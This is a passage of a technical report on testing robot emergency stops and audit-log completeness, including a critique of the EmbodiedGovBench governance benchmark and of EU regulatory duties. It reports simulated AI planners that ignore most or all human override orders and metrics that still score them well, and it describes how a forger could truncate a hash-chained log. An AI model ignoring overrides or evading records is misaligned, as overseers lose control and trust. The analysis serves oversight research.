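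The snapshot mode of ROS 2's recorder is particularly unsuitable for emergency stops. *Rosbag2*, the recorder's official documentation, describes this mode as keeping recent messages only in memory until a person or program asks to save them. This uses much less storage, but if the stop cuts the power before the request arrives, the messages in memory are lost.

The best remedy is to put the recorder on a circuit that the emergency stop doesn't cut. Where that isn't possible, a small battery or capacitor can keep it running long enough to finish writing. A recorder that draws 10 watts needs 100 joules to run for ten seconds, a tiny fraction of the energy in a phone battery. The sensors and network equipment that supply its data also need backup power, or the recorder will stop receiving data.

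### Records that disappear later

An entry with the wrong time may be as hard to find as a missing one. After a power cut, a computer without a battery-backed clock may restart with an old date. The entries about the restart are then dated before the accident, and an investigator who searches the log for the actual time of the restart won't see them.

Recorders such as Winfield and colleagues' ethical black box also overwrite their oldest records when storage fills up. At Orlov's load, a one-terabyte disk fills in 12 minutes, so a robot that went straight back to work could erase its record of an accident before the injured person reached hospital. An emergency stop should protect the records from the preceding minutes against overwriting.

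Staff may also delete records to make room, and anyone who fears blame has a reason to edit them. On ROS 2, another program can pause the recorder, which then discards every message until it resumes. The recorder should log each pause, and who ordered it, in a file that the pause doesn't affect. Winfield and colleagues point out in their account of Rose's fall that investigators without proper recorders and procedures have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

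### Tests for missing records

No single test covers all of these losses.

| How the record is lost | Test that can reveal it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No code reports the event | Seeded events, independent witness | Events the tester didn't trigger and the witness couldn't detect |
| The message gets lost or dropped | Sequence numbers, overload run | Losses at the very end of the log |
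| Data are still in memory when the power fails | Power cuts at random moments | Brief moments when a cut does unusual damage |
| The entry has the wrong time | Seeded events at known times | Clock errors that appear only after a restart |
| New data replace the entry | Readout after a long run | A robot that someone leaves running after an accident |
| Someone edits or deletes the entry | Hash chain with a copy kept elsewhere | Events that nobody ever wrote down |

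Sequence numbers are the easiest way to detect lost messages. The program that reports events numbers its messages in order, so a log that goes from 57 to 60 is missing two. That program has to assign the numbers itself, because if the recorder assigns them on arrival, lost messages never get a number and the log shows no gap.

In 51 recordings made with an early version of their logger, Smitterberg and Chen found two stalls, of 10.5 and 49.4 seconds. They could not tell whether the network had lost messages or whether the robot or the laptop had stalled. The same logs contained 1.6 million rows, but 90.3 per cent repeated the previous row because the logger wrote far more often than new data arrived. The current version stores the number of packets received and the number of errors in every row.

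When messages have no sequence numbers, testers often compare the number logged with the number expected. Ben Saadi and Istenes multiplied each sensor's nominal rate by the recording time to get the expected number. A satellite positioning receiver that sends four messages a second should produce 480 in a two-minute run. In some of their runs, the receiver's log contained more messages than expected, probably because of duplicates. If 30 messages went missing and 40 others arrived twice, the log would contain 490 and appear complete. The method also doesn't work for approvals and button presses, which have no expected rate.

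Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that never received one, so the tester seeds events. She causes a set of events, keeps a private list and later checks which appear in the log. She might ask the robot to open a forbidden cupboard, press pause twice in quick succession, or pull a cup out of the gripper. An odd detail, such as a request for exactly 37 millilitres, makes an entry easy to recognize. The supplier shouldn't see the list, because it could then easily make sure that those particular events were logged. If 57 of 60 seeded events of one kind appear, event recall for that kind is 95 per cent. The confidence intervals used for override trials apply here too.

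An overload run raises the volume of data until the recorder starts to drop messages. ROS 2's developers provide a tool for this, described in *rosbag2 performance benchmarking*, that reports the percentage of messages recorded. The tool generates random data, which hardly compress, so its results with compression are a poor guide to real sensor data. The tester should also insert stops and approvals during the overload and count separately how many of them are recorded.

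Power-cut tests need an outside reference as well. The robot's software sends numbered events to the recorder and to a second computer with its own power supply. A relay cuts the recorder's power at a random moment, and after the restart the tester compares the last event number in the log with the last one on the second computer. Stopping only the recording program can miss losses that a power cut would cause, because the operating system keeps running and can still save the data in its memory.

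The power cuts should come at random moments because some weaknesses last only milliseconds. If a cut can corrupt the file during 20 milliseconds of every second, each random cut has a 2 per cent chance of hitting that period, and it takes 149 cuts to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. A relay can make these cuts overnight while the arm stays parked. Some cuts should come from the emergency stop with the arm moving, since that is the only way to test the actual wiring.

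### Estimating what two records both missed

An independent witness such as a camera misses events too. If the tester treats its record as the truth, any event that neither the camera nor the log recorded drops out of the calculation. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for two incomplete records:

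N ≈ n1·n2/m

N is the true number of events, n1 and n2 are the numbers in each record, and m is the number that appear in both. Suppose the robot's log contains 180 events, the camera's record contains 150, and 141 appear in both. The formula then gives an N of about 191, so the log is about 94 per cent complete (180/191). The two records together contain 189 different events, so an estimated two or three are missing from both.

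The formula assumes that the camera's events are a fair sample of all events. The log contains 141 of the camera's 150 events, or 94 per cent, so it should also contain about 94 per cent of the rest. With a sample of 150, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 97 per cent. If clock differences made the tester miss five of the matches between the log and the camera, m would be 136 and the estimate would fall to 91 per cent.

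The formula assumes that the two records lose events independently. Suppose the camera and the logger share a power supply, and another 39 events took place while it was off. Neither record contains them, so n1, n2 and m stay the same and the estimate is still 94 per cent. The log actually contains 180 of about 230 events, or 78 per cent. Losses common to both records always make the log look more complete than it is. The obvious cause of such losses is an emergency stop that cuts power to both devices.

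Yu and colleagues' results at 20 per cent loss can be used to check the formula, since they knew how many messages had been sent. Out of every 1,000, the receiving program got 791 and rosbag2 got 790. Their figures imply that about 627 were common to both, so the formula estimates that 997 were sent, which is almost exactly right because the losses were independent. With the tool that reads the program's own packets, both records contained the same 801 messages. The formula then estimates that 801 were sent and that the record is 100 per cent complete, although a fifth of the messages had been lost.

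A witness should have its own power supply, clock and storage, and should not get its data from the robot's network. It must also be able to detect the events being checked. A camera can't detect an approval, so an estimate based on grasps doesn't apply to approvals. When the witness and the robot's log are likely to miss the same events, as in the seconds after a stop, seeded events are the better test because the tester already knows how many there were.

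### What a hash chain proves

All of these tests check for events missing from the log, while a hash chain protects the entries already in it. The chain uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same code with a modern hash function.

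The recorder calculates the code for the first entry and stores it. For the second entry, it combines the new text with the first code and calculates a code for both. It continues in this way, so that

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the code for entry i. To check the log, an investigator starts from the first entry and recalculates every code. If someone has changed "approval refused" to "approval granted" in entry 50, the code for entry 50 no longer matches. If the forger replaces that code too, the code for entry 51 is wrong, and so on to the end.

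A forger who controls the robot can change an entry and recalculate all the later codes. The chain therefore needs an anchor, a copy of the latest code stored where the robot's owner can't change it, such as on an insurer's computer. Each code depends on all the entries before it, so one short code protects the whole log up to that point.

| What happened to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an up-to-date anchor |
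|---|---|---|
| Someone changed entry 50 | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changed entry 50 and recalculated the later codes | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone removed the last 12 entries | Not detected | Detected |
| The recorder never wrote an event down | Not detected | Not detected |
| A program wrote a false entry | Not detected | Not detected |

Deleting the last entries is the easiest way to forge a chained log, because the first 188 entries of a 200-entry chain still form a valid chain. If an anchor is sent once a minute, someone can still delete up to the last minute of entries unnoticed. A final "log closed" entry would help in normal operation, but a power cut also prevents the recorder from writing one, so a missing one could mean either an emergency or a deletion. The most useful time to send an anchor is when someone presses stop, with another as soon as the robot is still,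 if the radio has power for long enough.

Even an anchored chain proves only that nobody altered what the recorder wrote. A log that captured only 188 of 200 events passes the same check as a complete one. The ethical black box draft offers less protection, because it gives each record its own non-cryptographic checksum. This catches accidental damage, but a forger can recalculate the checksum, and deleting a whole record leaves the others valid. If a chain were added, the recorder would have to keep the code of the last entry it overwrote, because it overwrites its oldest entries and investigators would need that code to check the rest.

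Blockchains, which store anchored chains on many computers at once, can lead to the same mistake of treating unaltered records as complete. *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) proposes programs that listen to ROS 2 messages and publish them to a shared ledger called IOTA. The paper describes the result as both tamper-proof and complete. It is plausible that the record is tamper-proof, but it doesn't follow that it is complete, because the programs listen as ordinary subscribers and can lose messages before they reach the ledger, in the same way as rosbag2.

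Yoon and Shao (2019) addressed part of this problem with their Accountable Data Logging Protocol, designed for systems like ROS, in which programs publish messages and others subscribe to them. The sender and the receiver both leave cryptographically signed evidence of each message, so if one of them hides or falsifies an entry, the other's evidence contradicts it. The log still has a gap if neither leaves evidence or if no program reports the event at all, which is the same kind of shared loss that affects the two-record estimate.

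*Towards Explainability in Robotics* reports that the protocol reduced a real robot's performance in a test. The overhead depends on the type of message. If the sender and receiver each add a 64-byte signature, a common size, a 320-byte message from a motion sensor grows by 40 per cent. A 2.7-megabyte point cloud hardly grows, but the computer has to run the hash function over all of it, perhaps 20 times a second. Signing only approvals, overrides and larger actions would add far less overhead and still cover the records an investigator most needs to trust.

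### Checks on aircraft and car recorders

Flight recorders are inspected regularly so that faults can be found before an accident. Annex 6 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets international standards for operating aircraft, calls for an inspection of the recordings every year, or every two years if the system has proved reliable. Technicians read out the data, check that the recording covers the required duration, and look at the error rate. They also examine a complete flight to see whether each value is plausible. A check for missing values wouldn't catch a rudder sensor stuck at one reading, but someone who looks at an entire flight should notice that the recorded rudder position never changes.

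Robot owners could copy this almost unchanged. Once a year, someone from outside the team would choose an ordinary shift, read out the log, and compare it with what the robot must have done. A log showing that the gripper never opened during 40 deliveries would suggest a recording fault, like the stuck rudder.

A crash can destroy the power supply of the car recorder that is recording it, which is closer to the problem with an emergency stop. The US regulation on event data recorders, Part 563, requires a field called "complete file recorded", which the recorder sets to yes or no after writing the other data. If the power fails halfway through, an investigator can tell that the file is unfinished. After the crash tests that the regulation refers to, this field must read "yes" and the data must remain readable for at least ten days.

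A robot could write such a field after every override, once the arm is still and all the required entries are stored. The field is more informative than a general completeness score because it covers the seconds in dispute. But it is still the recorder's report on itself, so a "yes" confirms only that the recorder saved the entries on its list.

Records can be lost when a recorder loses power. In December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216 crashed at Muan, South Korea, killing 179 people. The country's transport ministry reported that the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder had both stopped about four minutes before impact. They probably lost electrical power. Investigators had no recording of the crew's final decisions or of the aircraft's systems during the landing without wheels. Since 2010, the United States has required voice recorders on newly built airliners to have about ten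 minutes of independent power, but this aircraft was built in 2009. An annual readout would not have revealed the weakness, because the recorders worked as long as they had electricity.

### What logging costs

A recorder shares the processor, network and storage with the robot's other software. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer found in many robots, Yu and colleagues ran a standard ROS 2 tool that only measures how often messages arrive. At 1,000 large messages a second, the tool took up 42 per cent of the computer's capacity. When they tried to record 500 a second, the memory card couldn't keep up, and unwritten messages accumulated in memory, where a power cut would have erased them.

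More logging can therefore make a robot slower to obey. In the test where the recorder caused the receiving program to lose three quarters of its messages, the traffic included velocity commands. Yu and colleagues don't break the losses down by message type, but a stop sent over the same link would have been at risk. Override trials should run with the recorder set as it will be in daily use, and a few trials with it switched off would show how much of the latency it causes. If a supplier times the stop with the recorder off and measures completeness while the arm is parked, both figures can be excellent even though the robot never achieves them at the same time.

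Cameras and microphones also record people who have nothing to do with the robot's task. A care robot that keeps every image in case of an accident will record months of someone's private life, when only a few seconds would be needed to explain the accident. Saving images only around overrides and faults reduces this excess, but it depends on the robot detecting that something went wrong. Blurring faces protects bystanders but may hide where a person was looking when the robot's arm moved.

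Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-proof log. If the images are part of a hash chain, removing one makes the check fail, and if they are on a blockchain, nobody can remove them. If the recorder instead stores the images separately and puts only their hashes in the chain, the owner can delete an image of a visitor when the retention period ends without invalidating the chain. An investigator can still see that an image existed at that moment and that someone deleted it, and can check whether any other copy that turns up is genuine.

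## A benchmark that scores both properties

Qin and colleagues released EmbodiedGovBench in April 2026 to measure governance, by which they mean whether a robot's software stays within its permissions and under human control. Two of its seven dimensions are how the robot responds to human overrides and how complete its audit trail is. The other five are the use of forbidden capabilities, behaviour when conditions drift, recovery from failures, policies that carry over to new settings, and safety after software upgrades. Qin and colleagues contrast the benchmark with others such as SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE, which test whether a robot's planner avoids hazardous actions.

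A simulator suits this purpose well because it has a complete record of each run, which can supply the ground truth that a laboratory has to get from cameras and bus taps. The published results distinguish a system that accepts overrides and logs its decisions from systems that don't, but they are much less informative about how promptly a system obeys or how much of its activity it records.

### Rooms, rules and four systems

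The experiment ran in AI2-THOR, an open-source household simulator, using 20 floor plans of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The experiment had 125 scenarios, 25 in each of five tests: forbidden capabilities, drift, recovery, upgrades and human override. In the override test, a simulated supervisor interrupts a task and orders the system to stop, accept new constraints or end a chain of actions.

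A policy table marks each capability as allowed, forbidden or subject to review in each type of room. Fixed rules derive the correct behaviour from the table and the event that the simulator injects. This avoids disagreement between human judges, but if the table contained a mistake, the benchmark would score every system against the wrong behaviour. Qin and colleagues want independent experts to check the tables in future versions.

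About five scenarios in each test are dilemmas with no fully correct solution. Two policies may contradict each other, a supervisor may not answer in time, or the simulator may inject a logging gap that prevents a complete audit trail. The team added these scenarios so that even a well-governed system could not get a perfect score.

Four systems took the tests:

| System | How it chooses actions | Provision for overrides and audit |
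|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model proposes actions, and the system picks the one most likely to work, as in the robot planner SayCan | None |
| 1 | It picks whatever seems most likely to complete the task | None |
| 2 | It uses System 1's planner behind a filter that checks permissions, drift and software versions | Responds to overrides and has a trace logger |
| 3 | It generates Python code that combines the robot's skills, as in the method Code as Policies | None by design, though conditions in the code sometimes pick up an override |

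Qin and colleagues acknowledge that Systems 0 and 3 are simplified imitations of the published designs, so the two systems' scores are not results for SayCan or Code as Policies. The planning used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The override results

| | System 0 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides detected | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Overrides obeyed | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
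| Response latency (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Override integrity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task success | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

With 25 scenarios, System 3's rates correspond to 14 overrides detected and 10 obeyed, so it apparently detected four overrides but did not obey them. The best argument for the benchmark is that anyone who looked only at task success would choose System 0 or 1, which ignored every override.

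Systems 0 and 1 received these zeros because their designs include no way to detect an override. A real robot with such a planner would normally also have a stop button that bypasses it, so the result applies to the planning software, not to a whole robot.

System 2's perfect score needs similar caution. Twenty-five trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 11 per cent under the zero-failure bound, which assumes that failures could occur by chance. If the software checks for an override at every step and the simulator always delivers the message, the system will obey every order, however many trials are run. More scenarios of the same kind would make the statistics look stronger without testing what happens when a message is lost or the program is blocked, or whether the brake works.

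### A latency of zero for ignored orders

The two systems that ignored every override have the best latency in the table, although all their trials are censored and should have no latency value.

The same problem probably affects System 3. Its latency of 0.84 equals 14 × 1.5 / 25, the average if it took 1.5 units to respond to each of the 14 overrides it detected and the other 11 counted as zero. This is an inference from the table, since the paper doesn't describe the calculation. If it is right, System 3 took three times as long as System 2 to respond, not 1.7 times as long, which is the ratio of the published figures. Such round numbers would also suggest that the simulator assigned each system a fixed delay, which would make the latency an assumption of the experiment rather than a finding.

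The zeros can distort any combined score. Suppose a buyer averages the four override metrics equally, with latency inverted so that a higher figure is better. Qin and colleagues publish no such average, but their table gives these values:

| | System 0 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 − latency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
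| Integrity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

A system that never obeys scores 0.50, and one that obeys 40 per cent of the time scores 0.53. The system that never obeys gets half of its points from its zero latency and half from override integrity. Integrity apparently means keeping the state of the task consistent, which is easy for a system that ignores the override and continues its task. Without these two metrics, the four systems would average 0, 0, 1.00 and 0.48, which describes them far better.

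It is also unclear what the latency measures. The paper gives no unit or end event for the override test, so 0.50 could be half a second or half of some maximum. In the kitchen example, the "override latency" of 1.2 seconds is the time the supervisor took to approve. In the recovery test, System 2 has a latency of 0.12 seconds because of simulated human reviews, while the other three systems have zero because they include no human review. A lower latency in this test can therefore mean that people have no part in the decision. These numbers cannot be compared with the stopping times of real robots because none of them measures when a movement ended.

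### Success after an order to stop

If a robot finishes its task after an order to stop, the benchmark counts a success, whereas *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would count an unsafe success. Conversely, System 2 finished only 13 of its 25 tasks in the override test, but some of the other 12 may have ended as the supervisor ordered.

Qin and colleagues present System 2's lower task success as a tradeoff for good governance. Over all five tests, it completed 87 of 125 tasks, compared with 112 for Systems 0 and 1. The override test accounts for 12 of the 25 tasks in that gap, so almost half of the gap may be due to System 2 obeying overrides. Measuring the actual loss in task success would require a separate count of the tasks that System 2 failed to finish even though its orders allowed it to.

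System 3 obeyed 10 orders and disobeyed 15, yet completed 23 tasks. Even if it finished all 15 tasks in which it disobeyed, it must also have finished at least eight of the ten in which it obeyed. It may have obeyed mainly the orders that changed a constraint, which let a robot keep working, and ignored the orders to stop. If it obeyed no orders to stop, its 40 per cent compliance rate would be no better than zero for someone standing next to the robot. The paper doesn't break compliance down by type of order, so readers can't check this.

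### Audit completeness as all or nothing

The benchmark defines four metrics for the audit trail. The audit completeness score measures how much of the required trace exists, and principal attribution accuracy measures whether the trace lists the right person or system as responsible. The missing-edge count is the number of absent trace links, and the blame localization score measures how well the trace identifies the source of a failure. The experiment reports only the audit completeness score, and only for the test of forbidden capabilities, where Systems 0 to 3 score 0, 0, 1.00 and 0. It therefore does not measure whether a trace shows on whose authority a system acted, although the paper includes this in its definition of audit completeness.

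The paper lists the kinds of information a trace needs but gives no formula for the score, and it uses the score inconsistently. In the kitchen example, the robot that opens the cabinet without permission still gets 0.6, because its trace lacks only the decision on whether it was allowed to. In the experiment, System 0 gets zero in all 25 scenarios, which the paper attributes to the system not logging such decisions. The experiment therefore seems to give credit for only one type of entry. Such a score can detect whether a system has a permission log, but it can't distinguish a log that loses one entry in ten from one that loses nine in ten.

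Only System 2 was built with a trace logger, so the result was certain before the first run. Under the benchmark's own rules, a system without the necessary trace interface should count as unsupported, not as a failure, so the other three systems should have a dash in this column. The zeros are still defensible from a buyer's point of view, since an investigator can't use a log that doesn't exist. But they compare having a logger with having none, which is easier than comparing two loggers.

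The override test could have connected the two properties by checking whether the system logged each order. Its description includes logging the human intervention, but none of the reported metrics covers this. Override integrity can't include it, because Systems 0 and 1 score 1.00 on that metric even though they can't detect an override and so can't record one.

### What the accountability score contains

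Qin and colleagues combine override and audit metrics in an operational accountability score. With the default equal weights, the published formula is

accountability = [(1 − OL) + RTC + ACS + PAA + (1 − MEC) + BLS] / 6

OL is override latency and RTC is the share of correct decisions about when to ask for review. The other four terms are the audit metrics: completeness (ACS), attribution (PAA), missing edges (MEC) and blame localization (BLS). Latency and missing edges are scaled from 0 to 1. Compliance doesn't appear in this formula or in those for the benchmark's other three scores, which cover capabilities, recovery and upgrades. A system that ignores every override and has a latency of zero therefore gets full marks for latency, the only term that measures response speed.

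The reported scores don't seem to come from this formula, because the experiment gives no results for four of its six terms. They do match a simpler average of one figure from each test:

| | System 0 | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit completeness | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Drift detection | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Recovery test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upgrade detection | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
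| Override detection | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Average of the five | 0.504 | 0.392 | 0.976 | 0.568 |
| Reported accountability score | 0.504 | 0.392 | 0.976 | 0.568 |

The paper doesn't state this calculation either, but it matches the scores of all four systems to three decimals, which is probably not a coincidence. If this is how the team calculated the scores, neither compliance nor latency affects them. A version of System 2 that detected every override and disobeyed every one would still score 0.976. System 0 obeys no overrides and logs no decisions, yet it scores 0.504 because it often detects drifting sensors and new software versions, and because every system gets 1.00 in the recovery test.

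The reconstruction also shows that no injected logging gap lowered System 2's accountability score. The score is 0.024 short of perfect, all of it due to drift detection (a shortfall of 0.12 divided by five), and audit completeness is 1.00. If the five dilemmas in the test of forbidden capabilities were drawn at random from the three types, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them was a logging gap. If at least one was, the simulator prevented a complete audit trail but the metric still recorded a complete one.

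Qin and colleagues write that incomplete traces impose an unavoidable penalty on System 2. Missing records should lower its score for records, but here they didn't. The penalty could instead be elsewhere in its overall score, such as in its capability score, which is 0.972. The published formula would give 1.00, because System 2's violation rates in the test of forbidden capabilities are all zero.

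### How the benchmark's designers answer

Several of these problems matter less to a reader who ignores the combined scores, and Qin and colleagues recommend reading the separate dimensions first. The override table clearly shows that Systems 0 and 1 obeyed no override commands. But separate reporting can't fix an individual metric that is wrong, and the disobedient systems still rank ahead on latency.

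They also tried three sets of weights for the four main scores, and the ranking stayed the same each time. If the other three scores share the remaining weight equally, System 3 overtakes System 0 only when accountability makes up more than about 68 per cent of the total. But the two systems tie on recovery, so if recovery has 90 per cent of the weight, System 3 is ahead with only 10 per cent on accountability. The ranking therefore holds under moderate changes in the weights, but this check can't reveal a problem with the metrics inside each score.

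They partly accept the objection that the benchmark favours systems built like their own, and say this is deliberate because a system that hides its decisions is harder to govern and should score lower. They add that anyone can put an external permission checker and a trace logger around an opaque learned policy and enter the combination. This is a good answer, because an investigator needs a record, whether the policy or a separate program wrote it. It would be more convincing if the audit score could then distinguish a good logger from a poor one.

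The team included Systems 0 and 3 to answer an earlier criticism that the benchmark merely rewarded its own design. Both differ from System 1 in informative ways. For example, System 0 violates fewer permissions because it avoids unfamiliar actions, many of which happen to be restricted. But neither system provides much of a test on override and audit, because neither has a mechanism designed for them. An independently built system with its own override channel and logger would be a better comparison for System 2.

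Qin and colleagues concede that they have no evidence on whether a high score predicts fewer incidents in use. They say that finding out would take long-term studies comparing scores with incident rates and audit findings. Until such studies are done, they advise against using the score to predict whether a robot is ready for deployment.

### The companion experiments

System 2 resembles the software layer between planner and robot that the same team presents in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated arm with a mobile base. In their override test, the planner requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, some with a supervisor's approval and some without. The layer blocked all of the unapproved requests, and a version without the override interface blocked none.

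This confirms that the gate works as programmed. A random draw replaced the supervisor's decision, and nobody ordered the robot to stop mid-movement. The test therefore covers permission before an action, which is a useful form of human control but is different from overriding something the robot is already doing.

The layer's checks before an action took 0.47 microseconds on average, and 99 per cent took no more than 0.72. The team expects messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. Even a half-millisecond check would hardly delay a robot whose brakes need several hundred milliseconds to stop it, which weakens the common objection that such checks are too slow. But these timings cover only computing the decision, and the paper doesn't report the time from a stop command to the end of motion.

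The layer also watches actions in progress and can interrupt them. It detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that the simulator injected during movements, which largely reflects the 60 per cent average chance of detection that the experimenters had set. Detection was worst when a person came too close, at 24.8 per cent, because the layer reacts to this only in areas marked as shared with people. It won't stop the robot for someone who walks into an area marked as empty.

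The paper describes a log of every proposal, permission decision, alert and intervention, but it doesn't measure how complete that log is. The closest it comes is a check of 240,000 decision logs, in which the team found no action that had reached the robot without passing the layer's checks. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1,000 trials for each of six methods on each of eight tasks, or 48,000 in total, so it is unclear how many runs the check covered. More importantly, these are the layer's own logs, and an action that bypassed the layer might not appear in them. The paper rules out a bypass by assuming that the simulated robot accepts commands only from the layer.

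Unauthorized actions can also pass the checks. In one set of 1,000 trials, the layer allowed 17 of 507 unauthorized actions. The log would list each as approved, so a complete record of the layer's decisions could still be wrong about what the robot was authorized to do.

### Code and replication

Qin and colleagues say they have published the 125 scenario configurations and the random seed, and that the whole experiment takes about six hours on one graphics processor. AEROS Project, the team's page for its seven related papers, lists a different code repository for the benchmark than the paper does. In June 2026 the page listed all seven papers as under review and mentioned no replication by another group. The benchmark paper describes replication at other institutions as future work.

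The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, System 3 detects 40 per cent of drift events according to its description, but 88 per cent according to the results. So anyone repeating the experiment will need to find out which version of the code produced the published tables.

A replication could correct the main problems without new scenarios. The run logs should show which type of order each system received, whether it obeyed and when, so a second team could count obeyed stops separately and record no latency for ignored orders. The team could also test the audit score by deleting a known share of System 2's trace entries, including some from just after an override, and checking whether the score falls by a corresponding amount.

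## What laws and standards require to be shown

A manufacturer who sells a robot in the European Union must show that it meets the rules for machinery, but no law requires testing it on EmbodiedGovBench. A rule can set a number, such as a maximum stopping time, prescribe a test method, or state only a duty, such as stopping safely. A test house can fail a robot against a number with little argument, but with a duty it has to decide what is good enough. Nearly all the European rules on overrides and audit trails for robots are duties, and the only numbers in them are for how long to keep records.

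### The AI Act and its detour for machinery

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three purposes for the records: identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring it in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. The copy from DATUREX, a German data protection firm, shows that these include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For any other high-risk system, the manufacturer works out which events are relevant, so two suppliers with very different logs could both comply.

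Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters for robots that have to balance. But the article sets no time limit, so a halt after ten seconds could satisfy its wording as well as one after 0.3 seconds.

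Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same two dates apply to the logging duty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

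The Act's first annex has two lists of product laws, and the Omnibus also moved machinery from the first to the second. This change matters more for most robots, because AI in products covered by the first list has to meet the Act's requirements directly, while hardly any of the Act applies to products covered by the second. From August 2028, Articles 12 and 14 will therefore apply directly to high-risk AI in a surgical robot, which is a medical device, but not to high-risk AI in a warehouse robot, which is machinery.

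The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has been told to cover logging, human oversight and the provider's duty to retain logs, but not Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations using a high-risk AI system to keep its logs for at least six months. Unless the Commission goes further, that minimum won't bind an employer who has the only copy of a robot's log.

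The Omnibus also explains when AI counts as a safety component, which is one of the ways it can become high-risk. Its preamble excludes systems intended by the provider solely for automation, efficiency or convenience. A manufacturer could argue that a planner for delivering trays is only automation, while a regulator could answer that its mistakes can injure people. If the manufacturer's argument succeeds, the new requirements would cover the person detector that triggers a protective stop but not the planner that has to interpret instructions such as "not that cupboard".

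### Stopping under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 (van der Zwaan, 2026). The regulation excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It probably doesn't exclude a standard mobile manipulator that carries glassware in a laboratory.

The European Union requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". A single time limit would be hard to set because the fastest stop may create additional risks. A category 1 stop is slower than a category 0 stop but keeps the arm on its path, so either could comply, depending on what the arm is holding and who is nearby.

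Some duties can be tested without a numerical limit. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A tester can press and release the button in each mode and watch for movement, and the machine fails if it restarts even once, however fast it stopped.

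The regulation's section on stop controls does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, so the arm and the base of a mobile manipulator come under different provisions. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within "a specified time". The last condition in effect requires a heartbeat signal. But the regulation doesn't set the time limit, and Spot's stop service accepts timeouts of more than 18 hours. A test house would have to rely on the general requirement that a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard to reject such a setting.

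The regulation also limits what a remote supervisor can do through an autonomous mobile machine's supervisory function. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or indirectly, while doing so. These actions do not include sending the robot to a different bench. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive, which a tester can check by switching the function off.

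### Records that only an authority can demand

The Machinery Regulation has three requirements for records of software and decisions:

| Record | Machines covered | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions in the software and changes to it or its configuration | All | None stated |
| Log of data about interventions, and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale | All | Five years after the upload |
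| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |

The word "intervention" could mislead a buyer. In the first row, it means access to the machine's software or changes to it, whether legitimate or not. It probably means the same in the second row, since that provision pairs it with software uploads. If so, the five-year log would show that someone installed a new braking program, but not that a technician pressed stop.

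The third row could cover a stop, for instance when a learned person detector controls whether the arm halts. But it's unclear whether a policy is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after sale. On a narrow reading, the requirement wouldn't apply to most of today's learned policies, because manufacturers finish training them before sale.

The regulation also does not specify which data describe a decision. If a safety system makes ten decisions a second and the robot works 2,000 hours a year, storing one kilobyte per decision takes 72 gigabytes a year. Storing a 0.3-megabyte camera image with each decision would take about 22 terabytes. Most manufacturers would choose the smaller records, which would leave an investigator unable to replay a decision with the original images.

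She might not be able to see even a complete record. The five-year and one-year records are kept only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give access to an employer, an insurer or the colleague with the cut hand. They may have more success under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It gives an injured person three years to bring a claim and allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. But the Machinery Regulation permits manufacturers to delete decision data after one year, and one that does so may have nothing left to disclose in the second year.

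### Standards that are still drafts

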